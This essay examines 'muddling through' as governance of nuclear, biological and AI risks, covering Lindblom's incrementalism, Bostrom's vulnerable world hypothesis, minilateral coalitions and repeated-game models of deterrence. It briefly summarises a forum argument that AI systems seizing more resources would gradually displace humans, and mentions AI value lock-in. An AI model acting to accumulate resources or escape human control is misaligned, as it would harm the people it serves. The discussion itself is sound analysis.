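# Muddling through as a way to govern dangerous technologies

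## What does it mean to muddle through with a dangerous technology?

Muddling through means governing by taking small steps, adjusting to one another and correcting errors, without an overall plan or a central authority. The political scientist Charles Lindblom made the phrase famous in 1959, in an article about how American officials make policy. People now also use it in arguments about technologies that could cause vast harm, such as nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence. There it means the belief that the world can get by without a world authority or strong treaties, because rivals deter one another, governments and firms have reputations to protect, and those who break the rules tend to suffer for it.

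Lindblom's theory provides some of the best reasons to believe that muddling through can work for dangerous technologies, but its assumptions hold much better for highway budgets than for weapons.

### Lindblom's two methods

*The Science of "Muddling" Through* (Lindblom, 1959) opens with an administrator who has to form a policy on inflation. The administrator could start from first principles, listing every relevant value (full employment, reasonable business profits, the protection of small savings, the prevention of a stock market crash) and working out how much of each is worth how much of the others. The administrator would then list every possible policy, from abolishing prices and markets to removing all public controls, compare them all, and pick the one that scores highest.

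In the more modest alternative, the administrator aims to keep prices level, compromises that aim only for a few other goals such as full employment, and sets most other values aside for the time being. The administrator compares only a handful of policies, most of them close to the current one, and nobody expects the choice to be final. Lindblom called this "successive limited comparisons", or the branch method, and called comprehensive planning the root method. According to the University of Utah's course page *"Muddling Through"?*, a good policy under the root method is the best means to an agreed end, while under the branch method it is one that people can agree on, even if they want it for different reasons.

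Lindblom's main argument for the branch method was that nobody can really take a full overview. In *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures* (1961), he noted that the US federal budget ran to 2,000 pages, with many thousands more of committee hearings, and doubted that any person or committee could make all the comparisons an overview requires. Dividing the work among subcommittees helps, but someone still has to fit the parts together. In his words, "reason runs out, cannot bear the burdens imposed on it". Small steps also make mistakes less harmful, because an official who takes them can often correct an error before it grows.

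Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, and Leslie Pal (2011), in *Assessing incrementalism*, both concluded that the attack on comprehensive planning has held up well, and Pal found that behavioural economics had reinforced it. But Pal also noticed a gap in the reasoning, which is that people who know little do not always act cautiously. An official who lacks information and wants to look decisive may well gamble. In Lindblom's America, much of the caution came instead from the many competing interests that any official had to get past.

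### Coordination without a coordinator

Lindblom called the dealings among those interests partisan mutual adjustment. The partisans are decision-makers who look after their own values. They share no criteria, and they need not cooperate or even recognise a common problem.

His example is a highway programme. The President and some advisers want many more roads for national defence, economic development and relief from congestion. They don't consider the profits of existing toll roads, the homes in the way or church attendance. When the plan reaches Congress, representatives of the states and the toll-road authorities defend some of these neglected interests, and the plan changes. Other groups later lobby the officials who carry it out. Years afterwards, churchmen realise that too many people are out driving on Sundays and look for ways to win them back, perhaps without connecting the problem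 to the highway programme. Every decision-maker neglected something important, but other people defended most of what they neglected.

Lindblom describes several forms of adjustment. In atomistic adjustment, each party does as it likes and the others adapt, as in a competitive market. In deferential adjustment, the parties avoid interfering with one another, sometimes out of habit and sometimes to avoid a countermove. In strategic adjustment, they try to influence one another directly through argument, threats, promises, alliances or injury. Deterrence means preventing an act by making the actor expect to lose more than it would gain, and a state that holds back for that reason is deferring in Lindblom's sense. Economic sanctions are an example of strategic adjustment.

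*Two Different Ways of Doing Something* (Kolderie, 1983) reports a 1983 talk in which Lindblom was still making the case for mutual adjustment. He said that people on a busy pavement pass one another without collisions or instructions, and a string quartet plays without a conductor. The world's food and energy systems in effect work the same way, on a scale that central coordination has never matched. When mutual adjustment fails, people tend to turn to central control, although they could repair the faulty mechanism instead. But Lindblom also told a questioner that these mechanisms need designing. Somebody has to write, and occasionally change, a legislature's rules of procedure and a market's rules of conduct.

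### From Washington to a world without a government

Lindblom wrote about taxes, inflation, budgets and roads, mostly in one country, and not about catastrophe. Pal found no extended reference to the international system in any of Lindblom's accounts of the method, and added that even American national defence had never worked by mutual adjustment in Lindblom's sense. In the 1961 chapter, Lindblom mentions relations between nations as a warning, writing that mutual adjustment "could and does under some rules lead to violence, as between nations".

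Much of what made the method safe at home is missing abroad. Lindblom assumed that the main American parties agreed on fundamentals and quarrelled over details, and they operated under a constitution and courts. Rival nuclear powers have no such common ground, and no court can compel them. He also assumed that errors are easy to remedy. Pal doubts this even for domestic policy, because small decisions create institutions and supporters that are hard to dislodge. The doubt is far more serious for a dangerous technology. The churchmen could notice their problem years late without great harm, but after the release of an engineered pathogen, the people whose interests everyone neglected may have no later chance to speak up.

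*Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, a 2025 forum post about AI, uses "muddle through" for a future in which AI advances quickly, business carries on in a decentralised way, and things somehow turn out all right. It argues that ordinary humans would instead eventually lose out, even if the first advanced systems treat people decently, because systems that seize more resources will leave more copies of themselves and there would be no dominant coalition or authority to stop the process.

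A commenter in what they called the "muddle through" camp replied with the example of the steam engine. Someone who saw the first industrial engines in 1712 might have foreseen their use in mills and ships, but could not have foreseen nuclear weapons or the internet. A detailed plan drawn up then for a permanently good future would have failed and probably done damage. This applies Lindblom's argument about the limits of foresight to three centuries rather than next year's budget. It is a good argument against detailed plans, but it is less clear that it counts against a few firm prohibitions, since banning one kind of weapon does not require predicting the whole future.

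### Formal governance, informal order and the ground between

Formal international governance consists of binding treaties and international bodies with agreed powers to inspect, decide or enforce. Informal order is restraint that rests on deterrence, norms, reputation and punishment by other actors, without a body authorized to enforce it. Most real arrangements fall somewhere between the two.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is one of the more formal ways to govern a dangerous technology. Its members accept a binding ban, declare their stocks and relevant facilities, and admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. Yet even this treaty has weak enforcement. The organisation can suspend a cheating member's privileges and refer a grave case to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members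 can block action. Any further punishment is up to individual states.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is legally binding but has no inspectorate. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council; otherwise it must rely on its own intelligence services and on the suspect's fear of exposure or retaliation. Voluntary pledges are less formal. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading AI companies promised to publish plans for handling severe risks from their models. A company that breaks this promise may face bad press and lose the trust of governments, but the pledge carries no legal penalty. The norm against using nuclear weapons in war is the least formal, since it is unwritten. No treaty that binds the nuclear-armed states forbids such use outright, but none of them has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945.

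A treaty can set a clear rule, and inspectors can provide facts about who has broken it, but the penalty usually still comes from other states acting on their own account. Muddling through is therefore compatible with many treaties. Its defenders think the world can do without the strong kind, which would have an authority that can compel a great power. No such authority exists today. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) describes the present liberal international order as one that operates on national security, collective defence and deterrence. That puts the order well towards the informal end, despite all its institutions.

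### The semi-anarchic default condition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has given this state of affairs a name and a more exact description. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) Bostrom calls it the semi-anarchic default condition and lists three features:

1. Limited preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that almost everyone condemns.
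2. Limited global governance. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake.
3. Diverse motives. Many actors pursue money, power, status or comfort, and a few, whom Bostrom calls "the apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

The last of these matters most for informal order, because deterrence and reputation only work on actors who have something they mind losing.

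Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white or grey, and none has been black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Even if it is true, civilisation is not necessarily doomed, because the world might leave that condition in time. The changes needed depend on the type of vulnerability. For example, a weapon that any individual can build calls for different measures from one that gives states an incentive to strike first.

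In this hypothesis, "devastation" means that at least 15 per cent of the world's population dies or that world output falls by more than half for over a decade. Fifteen per cent of today's population is about 1.2 billion people; the Second World War killed roughly 3 per cent of the world's population. Bostrom deliberately set the threshold below human extinction, but high enough that even people who distrust surveillance or world government might accept a good deal of both to prevent such a loss. The same threshold defines a catastrophe in the argument over muddling through. By that definition, a chemical attack that kills thousands is not a catastrophe, although it is an atrocity and may reveal a lot about how well informal order works.

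### The argument, and three claims that people run together

Set out as premises, the case for muddling through goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody can foresee the course of a dangerous technology well enough to plan for it comprehensively.
2. Most actors able to cause a catastrophe have something to lose, and others can usually detect a serious breach and make it costly.
3. Most of these actors will therefore hold back, and the rest will be few and weak enough for others to contain.
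4. When restraint fails, the damage will usually stop short of catastrophe, and people will mend the arrangements afterwards.
5. A central authority strong enough to do better is either out of reach or dangerous in its own right.
6. So the world does best to rely on informal order and improve it piece by piece.

Lindblom's work supports the premise about foresight fairly directly. It gives much less support to the idea that failures will stay small. Lindblom could assume this for tax policy, but anyone applying his argument to pathogens has to show it. The step about containing the few who do not hold back is vulnerable to the apocalyptic residual, because if a weapon is destructive enough and easy enough to make, one person whom nobody can deter is enough to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom partly agrees with defenders of muddling through about the dangers of a central authority, since a world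 government that fell to a pernicious ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

Someone who endorses the conclusion may have any of three claims in mind, and they need different evidence.

The claim that informal order has worked so far is historical, so the relevant evidence is the record of crises, broken rules and the responses to them, and near misses, which are events that could have led to catastrophe but did not. The absence of catastrophe is not enough to establish the claim, because restraint must have prevented it. Bostrom attributes the absence of a black ball to luck. He also partly credits international treaties and anti-proliferation efforts for the fact that only nine states have nuclear weapons, and to that extent the success was not purely informal.

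The absence of a catastrophe so far is weaker evidence than it seems that muddling through will keep working. If the chance of a catastrophe had been 1 per cent in every year since 1945, the world would still have had about a 44 per cent chance of reaching 2026 without one, so the fact that it did is weak evidence against a risk of that size. At the same rate, it would have only a 37 per cent chance of getting through another century. Better evidence comes from examining how the restraint works and whether the same mechanisms would apply to the next technology. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both difficult and expensive to produce. If muddling through has worked mainly because of that bottleneck, success with nuclear weapons is little evidence that it would work for a weapon without one.

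The remaining claim is that informal order is better than any alternative we could get. Evidence for it has to cover the alternatives too: whether states would agree to them, how long that would take, and what the people in charge would do with the power. One can accept this claim and still doubt the forecast that muddling through will end well. The commenter with the steam engine was "hard-pressed even to say it makes it likely" that it would, and supported it for want of anything better. Conversely, informal order could have a spotless record and still be a worse bet than some treaty that states would sign. The comparison depends heavily on which alternative is being considered. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) separates writers who support a softer form of "governance" from those who look toward a full world state, and a decisive objection to a world state may not apply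 to a treaty with good inspectors.

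## Why might muddling through be better than a central authority?

Someone has reason to prefer muddling through to a central authority if they believe the authority would do worse or will never be built. Defenders argue that planners know too little, that central power is itself dangerous, and that formal bodies are too deadlocked to be a real option. These arguments are fairly independent, so a reader can reject one and keep the others.

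### Planning from the steam engine

The commenter who invoked the steam engine of 1712 worried about bad forecasts, but also thought that a long-range plan made that year would have done the most harm wherever it succeeded in changing something drastically. People can ignore a plan that goes wrong unless it has real power behind it. The commenter advised working on problems already in view, including the prospect of an authoritarian future with no way out.

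Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever* (2026), offer Karl Marx as a historical parallel. Marx saw real pressures in early industrial society, such as falling wages and the accumulation of capital in few hands. He extended those trends, predicted a crisis, and called for an entirely different kind of society. Instead, wages rose and democracies built welfare states whose details nobody could have predicted. Goldstein and Salib also borrow an argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek about why better computers would not make central planning work. Much of the knowledge an economy depends on is tacit, meaning that people have it but cannot put it into words. Some of it may not exist until people face real prices and have to choose.

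Both examples benefit from hindsight, since we know the world came through industrialisation. The European alliances of 1914 would suggest a gloomier conclusion about leaving rivals to adjust to one another. Hayek's argument is about deciding who should get which goods, which takes far more scattered knowledge than banning one kind of weapon. Even a standing power to inspect and to halt may not need a plan. A fire brigade can work without knowing where next year's fires will be, and a town has more reason to keep one if it can't predict them.

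The economist Robin Hanson's version of the argument is harder to answer in this way. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a blog post about Bostrom's paper of the same name, applies the lawyers' saying that "bad cases make bad law". Bostrom supports stronger governance with extreme and perhaps unlikely scenarios, such as a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery. But we can also imagine extreme and unlikely scenarios in which stronger governance is disastrous, and it is very hard to weigh one set against the other. Hanson also suspects that existing institutions handle extreme scenarios especially badly, citing the policy world's response to early fears about nanotechnology. He would rather prioritize improving governance than minimize it, so that people can get more of its benefits with fewer of its drawbacks.

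### The dangers of central power

Bostrom lists several dangers of strong global governance. A world authority would be a single point of failure, which a pernicious ideology or a special interest could capture. It could also reduce useful competition and variety among states. Because it would be further from ordinary people than national governments are, many might see it as illegitimate, and its officials might more easily become sluggish or drift away from the public interest.

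The loss of policy experiments may be the least obvious of these dangers. When there are many governments, people can compare the results of a bad policy in one country with what happens in others. Market economies, for example, helped people see that the Soviet economy was stagnating. If a single world authority made the same mistake, it could blame the weather or human nature, and nobody could point to a counterexample.

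Hanson, who doubts that individuals are becoming more destructive, complained that Bostrom had passed too quickly over the downsides of stronger policing and governance. In the version Hanson read, Bostrom said he would say "almost nothing about the potential downsides", partly because people already knew them well. Hanson replied that anyone looking for new advantages of governance should look equally hard for new disadvantages. His complaint about method is fair, although it does not show that the disadvantages are larger than the advantages.

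Advanced AI may give central authority a new disadvantage. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could preserve a regime's values indefinitely, a possibility known as lock-in. Dictators eventually die and bureaucracies drift from their purpose, but AI systems might do neither. In discussing this argument, Goldstein and Salib point out that it assumes a "dominant institution" with no serious military or economic rival, and that no institution has ever held that position. They think that elections, separated powers and individual rights make it hard for such an institution to emerge. A world authority that could police every laboratory and overrule every army would come much closer to being one than any state has.

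They also give a numerical example, which they aim at the idea of seizing power for good ends. Suppose a small, well-meaning group could end democracy and steer society to a future worth 50 per cent of the best possible, but had only a 20 per cent chance of success. Suppose liberal institutions would certainly reach a future worth 45 per cent. If failure is worth nothing, then:

- seizing power is worth 0.20 × 50 = 10 per cent of the best possible future;
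- keeping liberal institutions is worth 1.00 × 45 = 45 per cent.

The weak point is that the second line treats the liberal path as certain to succeed, when Bostrom's concern is that a world of dispersed power may destroy itself. On these figures, though, the liberal path would still be the better choice unless its chance of success fell below about 22 per cent. If the group had an 80 per cent chance instead, its plan would be worth 40 per cent, and the liberal path would need to succeed about 89 per cent of the time to match it. The example therefore can't settle which path is better, but it shows how much depends on whether a central authority would stay decent.

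There are two good replies to the argument that a central authority would be dangerous. First, a tyrant would gain much less by seizing an inspectorate that can enter biological laboratories, but has no army and no power to tax, than by seizing a world state. Second, muddling through does not guarantee that power stays dispersed. If rivals race for a decisive weapon and one of them wins, the winner may become a central authority that nobody had the chance to design or restrain.

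### What *Liberalism Forever* defends

*Liberalism Forever* supports muddling through only in part, because Goldstein and Salib defend market economies in which democratic governments play an active role. These markets depend on property law and liability for harm, and the governments tax, redistribute and break up monopolies, as the United States did with Standard Oil. Goldstein and Salib deny that they are arguing for complacency, and say that liberal institutions may need radical changes to cope with AI systems that trade, own property or vote.

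Goldstein and Salib's argument about correcting errors relies on elections. Voters do not have to know which policy is best, only notice that things are going badly and remove the people in charge. The losers accept the result because they may win next time. But a state cannot vote out the government of a rival nuclear power. When they imagine a civilisation spread across many planets, Goldstein and Salib give it layers of federation and some basic constitutional rules for peaceful relations between worlds, which is more than the present world has.

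One unusual argument from Bostrom's hypothesis is that if powerful weapons become cheap, rulers will have more to fear from their citizens, so democratic institutions that let rulers make credible promises to those citizens will become more valuable. This may be right about citizens whose grievances a government can settle, but it doesn't help with Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual", who have no interest in a bargain.

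The paper does support the belief that many centres of decision with ways to remove bad leaders will usually do better than a single centre with no way to remove them. This is a reason to fear an unaccountable world authority, and also to want more accountability between states than informal order provides.

### Governing by clubs and coalitions

Even people who would welcome a strong world body may doubt that they can have one. Stewart Patrick, a scholar of international institutions, and the political scientist Daniel Drezner have both defended what they call "good enough" global governance. In *Good Enough Global Governance*, a notice for his 2014 *Foreign Affairs* article, Patrick conceded that the clutter of informal groups "may be unsightly", but thought it was here to stay and that the challenge was to make it work as well as possible. Drezner's *The System Worked* (2014) offers an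 encouraging case, arguing that international economic institutions kept the 2008 financial crisis from becoming another Great Depression.

*The New "New Multilateralism"* (Patrick, 2015) explains why formal bodies change so slowly. The people who designed the United Nations and the World Bank in the 1940s started almost from scratch, with a dominant United States and about 50 countries to satisfy. Their successors face more than 190 countries, and those that benefit from the existing rules can usually block new rules. In 2015, the International Energy Agency still based its members' votes on how much oil they had consumed in 1974, and China and India were not members.

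Governments that cannot reform the old bodies work around them. They form small groups of the countries that matter for a given problem, an approach known as minilateralism, and they often prefer voluntary codes to treaties. Some of these groups have dealt with dangerous technologies:

- In 2003, the United States and a handful of like-minded countries started the Proliferation Security Initiative to intercept shipments related to weapons of mass destruction. Other states could join if they accepted the founders' principles.
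- At the Nuclear Security Summits, about fifty countries with nuclear weapons or materials met every two years to keep them away from terrorists. Each was expected to bring a voluntary pledge, which diplomats called a "gift basket".

Small groups can move fast, take on one part of a problem at a time and try different methods. They also allow rivals to cooperate on one issue while they disagree on others. Patrick mentions the fleet that fought Somali pirates, which included ships from the United States and its allies but also from China, Russia and India.

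An informal club of governments can even gain the means to enforce its standards. The Financial Action Task Force began in 1989 as a project of the G7, a group of rich democracies, to fight money laundering. It publicly identifies which jurisdictions cooperate and which don't, and both the International Monetary Fund and the UN Security Council have since endorsed its standards. It is probably the best model that defenders of muddling through have for strengthening an informal arrangement. But money laundering is a favourable case, because governments that fail to meet the standards usually want access to the banks of those that do.

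### The formal bodies in 2025 and 2026

Events since Patrick's 2014 article have strengthened the argument from feasibility. In 2024, the UN Security Council held a record number of meetings but passed fewer resolutions than in any year since 1991, according to *The Institutional Dynamics of Global Governance in Hard Times* (Faude and Karlsrud, 2025). The United States has since left the World Health Organization, the Paris Agreement on climate change and dozens of other bodies and agreements, according to *Global Governance in the Twenty-First Century* (Kahler, 2026). It has also cut its voluntary contributions to UN humanitarian work from nearly $9.9 billion in 2024 to $2 billion. As of January 2026, no other donor had moved to fill the gap, according to *The Middle Power Moment* (Patrick, 2026).

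"Gridlock" is too simple a word for the state of international cooperation. *Retreat, Rebel, Replace, or Reform?* (Romero and Patrick, 2026) finds that the second Trump administration has treated some international institutions differently from others rather than rejecting them all. Other countries have sometimes gone ahead without the United States, as when the World Health Assembly adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025. That is an achievement for a universal body, although the agreement is weaker without a country that has so much of the world's biotechnology industry.

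Many leaders have drawn the same conclusion Patrick did in 2014. Policy Magazine's *The False Choice Behind Values-Based Realism* describes a recent essay, "Prepare for a world of ad hoc coalitions", by Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney and Finnish President Alexander Stubb.

Kahler blames much of the formal bodies' failure on leaders who concentrate power in themselves, surround themselves with loyalists and hear mostly what they want to hear. Such leaders break commitments easily and misread what other governments intend. Both habits damage treaties and also deterrence, which only works if each side understands the other's threats and believes them. The failure of formal governance is therefore weak evidence that informal order will do better, because some of the same causes may undermine both.

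Kahler sees some hope for modest arrangements. When every major power wants to avoid the same outcome, such as an accidental nuclear war, they may need only agreed practices for handling a crisis, which are easier to get than a new arms control treaty. Kahler thinks some risks from AI may be of this kind. But he considers the major powers indispensable to nuclear arms control, so a coalition of willing smaller states cannot take their place.

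### What clubs cannot replace

The political scientist Thomas Weiss is a sharp critic of "good enough" governance. In *1945's Lesson*, Plesch and Weiss (2015) reply to Patrick and Drezner and accuse them of giving up on the United Nations. Plesch and Weiss argue that networks, companies and campaigners do useful work but can do little to manage great-power rivalry or control the spread of advanced weapons.

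Plesch and Weiss draw their evidence from the alliance that fought the Second World War, which called itself the "United Nations" more than three years before its members signed the UN Charter. The allies set up a relief agency, to which the more fortunate among them gave 1 per cent of national income, and a commission that supported the indictment of 36,000 people for war crimes. They also planned the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, with Stalin's government taking part. Plesch and Weiss take this as proof that states can build strong institutions when they fear annihilation, and remark that today's leaders in Moscow and Beijing are no more difficult than Stalin was.

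The wartime allies showed that rival powers can build things together, but they had a common enemy, and much of their cooperation gave way to rivalry once that enemy was gone. The 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy failed within a few years, even though the bomb's destructive power was already well known.

In 2015, soon after making the case for clubs, Patrick wrote that there was little concrete evidence that informal groups achieved more than formal ones. The Major Economies Forum, which brought together the seventeen largest emitters of greenhouse gases, had accomplished almost nothing as a body. The G20, the club of the largest economies, had promised to review its members' economic policies, but neither the members nor the International Monetary Fund would criticise a government that fell short. Patrick also thought that the financial rescue that impressed Drezner owed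 a lot to collective panic, and noted that the push for reform faded once economies began to recover at different speeds.

Patrick also noticed a less obvious drawback of coalitions. Large bodies that cover many subjects let countries trade a concession on one subject for a concession on another. States without nuclear weapons had agreed to help stop their spread partly because the nuclear powers promised them access to peaceful nuclear technology. If each subject has its own group, such bargains are harder to make, and poorer countries have less reason to join an effort whose rules they didn't help write. By 2026, Patrick was comparing governing by coalition to "an endless series of pickup basketball games", and warned that coalitions could not entirely replace permanent bodies.

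Faude and Karlsrud describe two rival views of today's informal bodies. One is that they are a useful adaptation to a changed world, and the other is that they help great powers escape constraint. Even people who hold the favourable view concede that informal bodies are a poor choice when states disagree strongly over who gets what, when members are likely to cheat, and when cheating is hard to detect. A secret biological weapons programme, for example, is very hard to detect. Informal bodies are better at setting common standards, sharing information and building trust, and they often work best alongside a formal organisation that has staff and legal powers.

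### Building institutions before they are needed

Defenders of muddling through can accept nearly all of this and still argue that, because strong institutions are costly and risky, the world should wait to build them until a specific technology is shown to require them. Bostrom's answer is that it may be too late by then. If a discovery allowed individuals to kill hundreds of millions of people with materials that anyone can buy, a system able to stop them might have to be in place before the discovery. Training inspectors, building detection systems and getting rival governments to trust the arrangement would take years, and the new weapon might spread in months.

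Patrick (2025) argues in *League of Nations Redux?* that big changes in international cooperation have required three things: a catastrophe that sweeps away old institutions, new ideas about what should replace them, and powerful states willing to lead. He finds all three lacking today. If he is right, the world can usually build strong institutions only after the event they should have prevented. That sequence was tolerable after the 2008 financial crisis because there was still an economy to repair, but it would be a terrible way to prepare for an engineered pandemic.

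The argument about timing starts from the same premise as the steam engine argument, that nobody can say which invention will be the dangerous one, but reaches a different conclusion. Bostrom sees value in a general capacity to respond because the danger can't be identified in advance. But a general capacity is also the easiest kind for a tyrant to misuse. Bostrom acknowledges that building the tools for "turnkey totalitarianism" is a risk even if nobody intends to use them. He suggests limiting the risk by requiring several independent parties to give permission before the system can operate. It is an open question whether such a safeguard would survive a real emergency, when every delay looks reckless.

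Coalitions could start earlier, without waiting for every state to agree, but their record on speed is mixed. In January 2021, a group led by France and Costa Rica began to campaign for protecting 30 per cent of the world's land and sea, and the members of the UN biodiversity convention adopted the goal less than two years later. The Financial Action Task Force has had far more influence on what governments do, but it has been at work since 1989 and still has only forty members. A dangerous technology would require a body that can check whether states are meeting a target, and building such a body has tended to take much longer than agreeing on the target.

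## How can rules hold when nobody is in charge?

Until a body exists that can monitor and punish states, a rule between rivals holds only if the rivals find it worth keeping. Game theorists have worked out when that happens in a simple model called the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The model suggests that a rule is more likely to hold when the temptation to break it is small than when it is large. Economists have since run versions of the game with thousands of people, mostly students, and other scholars have looked for similar behaviour among villagers and medieval merchants.

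### When does cheating pay?

Suppose two rival states have agreed not to build a certain weapon. In each round, which we can think of as a year, each state either keeps the agreement (cooperates) or breaks it (cheats). A state can end the year with any of four payoffs:

- T, the temptation, if it cheats while the other cooperates;
- R, the reward, if both cooperate;
- P, the punishment, if both cheat;
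- S, the sucker's payoff, if it cooperates while the other cheats.

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. If the states play only once, each does better by cheating whatever the other does, because T > R and P > S. They both cheat and get P, although both prefer R.

If they play every year, each can respond to what the other did last time. The harshest simple response is the "grim trigger", in which a state cooperates until the other side cheats, then cheats forever. Whether this threat works depends on how much a state cares about the future. Let d be the weight it puts on the next round compared with this one, so a state with d = 0.9 values 10 next year as much as 9 now. A government has a low d if it is impatient, or if it doubts that it will still be in power, or still dealing with the same rival, next year.

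A state that always cooperates gets R every round. Added up with the proper weights, that is worth

R + dR + d²R + … = R / (1 − d).

A state that cheats now gets T once and P in every later round, which is worth

T + dP / (1 − d).

Cooperation can last if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − d) gives R ≥ (1 − d)T + dP, and rearranging gives

**d ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).**

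With R = 3, P = 1 and T = 5, a state has to put a weight of at least 0.5 on the next year. That minimum rises to about 0.86 if T is 15 and about 0.93 if T is 30.

So far the victim always notices. In practice a state may hide its cheating, or others may see it and do nothing. Let q be the chance per round that others both see the cheating and punish it. If spies catch four violations in five but other states respond to only half of those, q is 0.4. Cheating for one round brings an immediate gain of T − R. With probability q it also costs the cheater R − P in every round from the next one on, a loss worth d(R − P)/(1 − d) today. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if q times that loss is at least as large as the gain:

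**q ≥ (1 − d)(T − R) / (d(R − P)).**

If the condition holds for one round of cheating, it holds for any number of rounds, because a cheat who gets away with it faces the same choice again the next year.

With R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.9, the future loss is worth 0.9 × 2 / 0.1 = 18. The table compares this with the loss for a less patient state and a more patient one.

| T | Immediate gain | q needed if d = 0.8 | q needed if d = 0.9 | q needed if d = 0.99 |
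|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 15 | 12 | impossible | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| 30 | 27 | impossible | impossible | 0.14 |

The top row is encouraging for muddling through. When cheating gains little, a one-in-nine chance of being caught and punished is enough to deter a fairly patient state (d = 0.9), so deterrence can work even with poor detection and unreliable allies. At T = 15 the chance has to be two in three. At T = 30, or any T above 21, the same state will cheat even if punishment is certain. Patience makes a large difference, though, so two people who disagree about whether informal order could restrain a very tempting technology may be disagreeing about how far ahead leaders look.

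The grim trigger is also an extreme assumption, because governments rarely punish for ever. If the others punish for five years and then forgive, the cheater's loss at d = 0.9 falls from 18 to about 7.4. That still deters cheating at T = 5 if q is at least 0.27, but no value of q is high enough to deter it at T = 15. The advantage of forgiving is that an agreement can survive a false alarm. If false alarms set off the grim trigger in 5 per cent of years, half of all such agreements would collapse within 14 years even if nobody cheated.

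Punishment can also be harsher than a return to mutual cheating. Other states might also cut off trade, pushing the cheater down to 0 a year rather than 1. At T = 30 the loss would then be worth 27, equal to the gain, which would be just enough to deter cheating if detection and punishment were certain.

Neither condition includes the victim's payoff, S, because a selfish cheat gives no weight to the harm it does. But S still matters to a player deciding whether to trust a rival. According to *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), game theorists often also require that 2R > T + S, so that the players can't do better by taking turns to cheat each other. If R is 3, S must then be below −9 when T is 15 and below −24 when T is 30. In such a game, a player who trusts the wrong rival for a single year can lose as much as it would gain from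 many years of cooperation.

### Why cooperation may still fail

Even when the conditions for lasting cooperation are met, cooperation may never start. If each state expects the other to cheat every year, neither gains by being the only one to cooperate, so permanent cheating is also stable. Game theorists have proved, in results known as folk theorems, that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any pattern between full cooperation and permanent cheating. We therefore have to observe people playing to learn which patterns they actually follow.

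Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 subjects and more than 157,000 choices. In the repeated games, a random draw after each round decided whether the same pair would play again, and the chance of another round took the place of d. They estimated first-round cooperation for one set of modest payoffs. In people's first game, increasing the chance of another round from about 0.1 to about 0.9 raised cooperation only from 49 to 62 per cent. By their fifteenth game, the same change raised it from 20 to 81 per cent.

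People evidently had to play many complete games to learn how much the future mattered. This is a problem for muddling through because states can't replay their first encounter with a particular dangerous technology, although some of their centuries of experience with one another presumably carries over.

Dal Bó and Fréchette also found that the bare condition is not enough to make most people cooperate. Cooperation was high only where cooperating was a good bet even for someone quite unsure what the other player would do. It fell when the gain from cheating was larger and when the person cheated lost more, so S matters too. In the pooled experiments, the biggest gain from cheating was about 2.6 times the difference between R and P. In the table, the gain is 6 times that difference at T = 15 and 13.5 times at T = 30. The experiments therefore provide very little evidence about the temptations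 that ought to worry us most.

*Facing the Grim Truth* removes uncertainty about the other player by pairing subjects with a robot. Subjects did best to cooperate whenever the chance of another round was above 0.5. First-round cooperation rose from 9.5 per cent when that chance was 0.1 to 76 per cent when it was 0.7. At 0.7, about a quarter of subjects still cheated in the first round, even though cooperating would have earned them more. An arrangement that only just makes cooperation worthwhile therefore leaves too little margin when some actors miscalculate.

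### Reputation and other people's quarrels

In the two-player model only the victim punishes, but reputation lets third parties punish too. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky 2022) uses the example of eBay, where a buyer and seller may live thousands of miles apart and never trade again. Refusing to trade again doesn't punish a dishonest seller who never expected a second deal, but the buyer can leave a bad rating, and later buyers who see it may stay away.

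In the model, third parties raise q, because more people may notice a violation, and they increase what the cheat stands to lose. Suppose that cheating one partner costs a state two relationships of equal value. The loss at d = 0.9 doubles to 36, and a temptation of 30, which the victim alone could not deter, can now be deterred if q is at least 0.75. This assumes that the gain stays the same. If the state can exploit both partners at once, its gain may double too, and the second partner then adds nothing to deterrence. A weapon that gives its owner power over everybody is closer to this second case than to a bad sale on eBay.

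Even on eBay, a cheated buyer who expected the seller to retaliate had a reason to keep quiet. In data from 2006 and 2007, sellers disproportionately rated buyers just after the buyers had rated them, especially when both ratings were bad. In 2008 eBay stopped letting sellers give buyers bad ratings, probably to prevent this retaliation. States have the same problem when an accusation would bring a counter-accusation or the loss of a gas supply, and no company can change the rules for them. Disgraced online traders can also come back under new names. Front companies and small groups can do the same, though states can't easily.

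Third parties may also care more about some victims and offenders than others. In rural western Kenya, Edward Miguel and Mary Kay Gugerty found that ethnically mixed areas had worse-funded primary schools and worse-maintained wells. The minutes of school committees there recorded fewer sanctions and less verbal pressure against parents who fell behind on their fees. Wolitzky discusses this alongside laboratory experiments in Kampala, where people were more generous to members of their own ethnic group only if the recipients could see who the giver was. That suggests they feared punishment from their own group more than they felt affection for it. If blocs of states behave the same way, reputation will restrain a state's behavior toward its own bloc better than its behavior toward other blocs.

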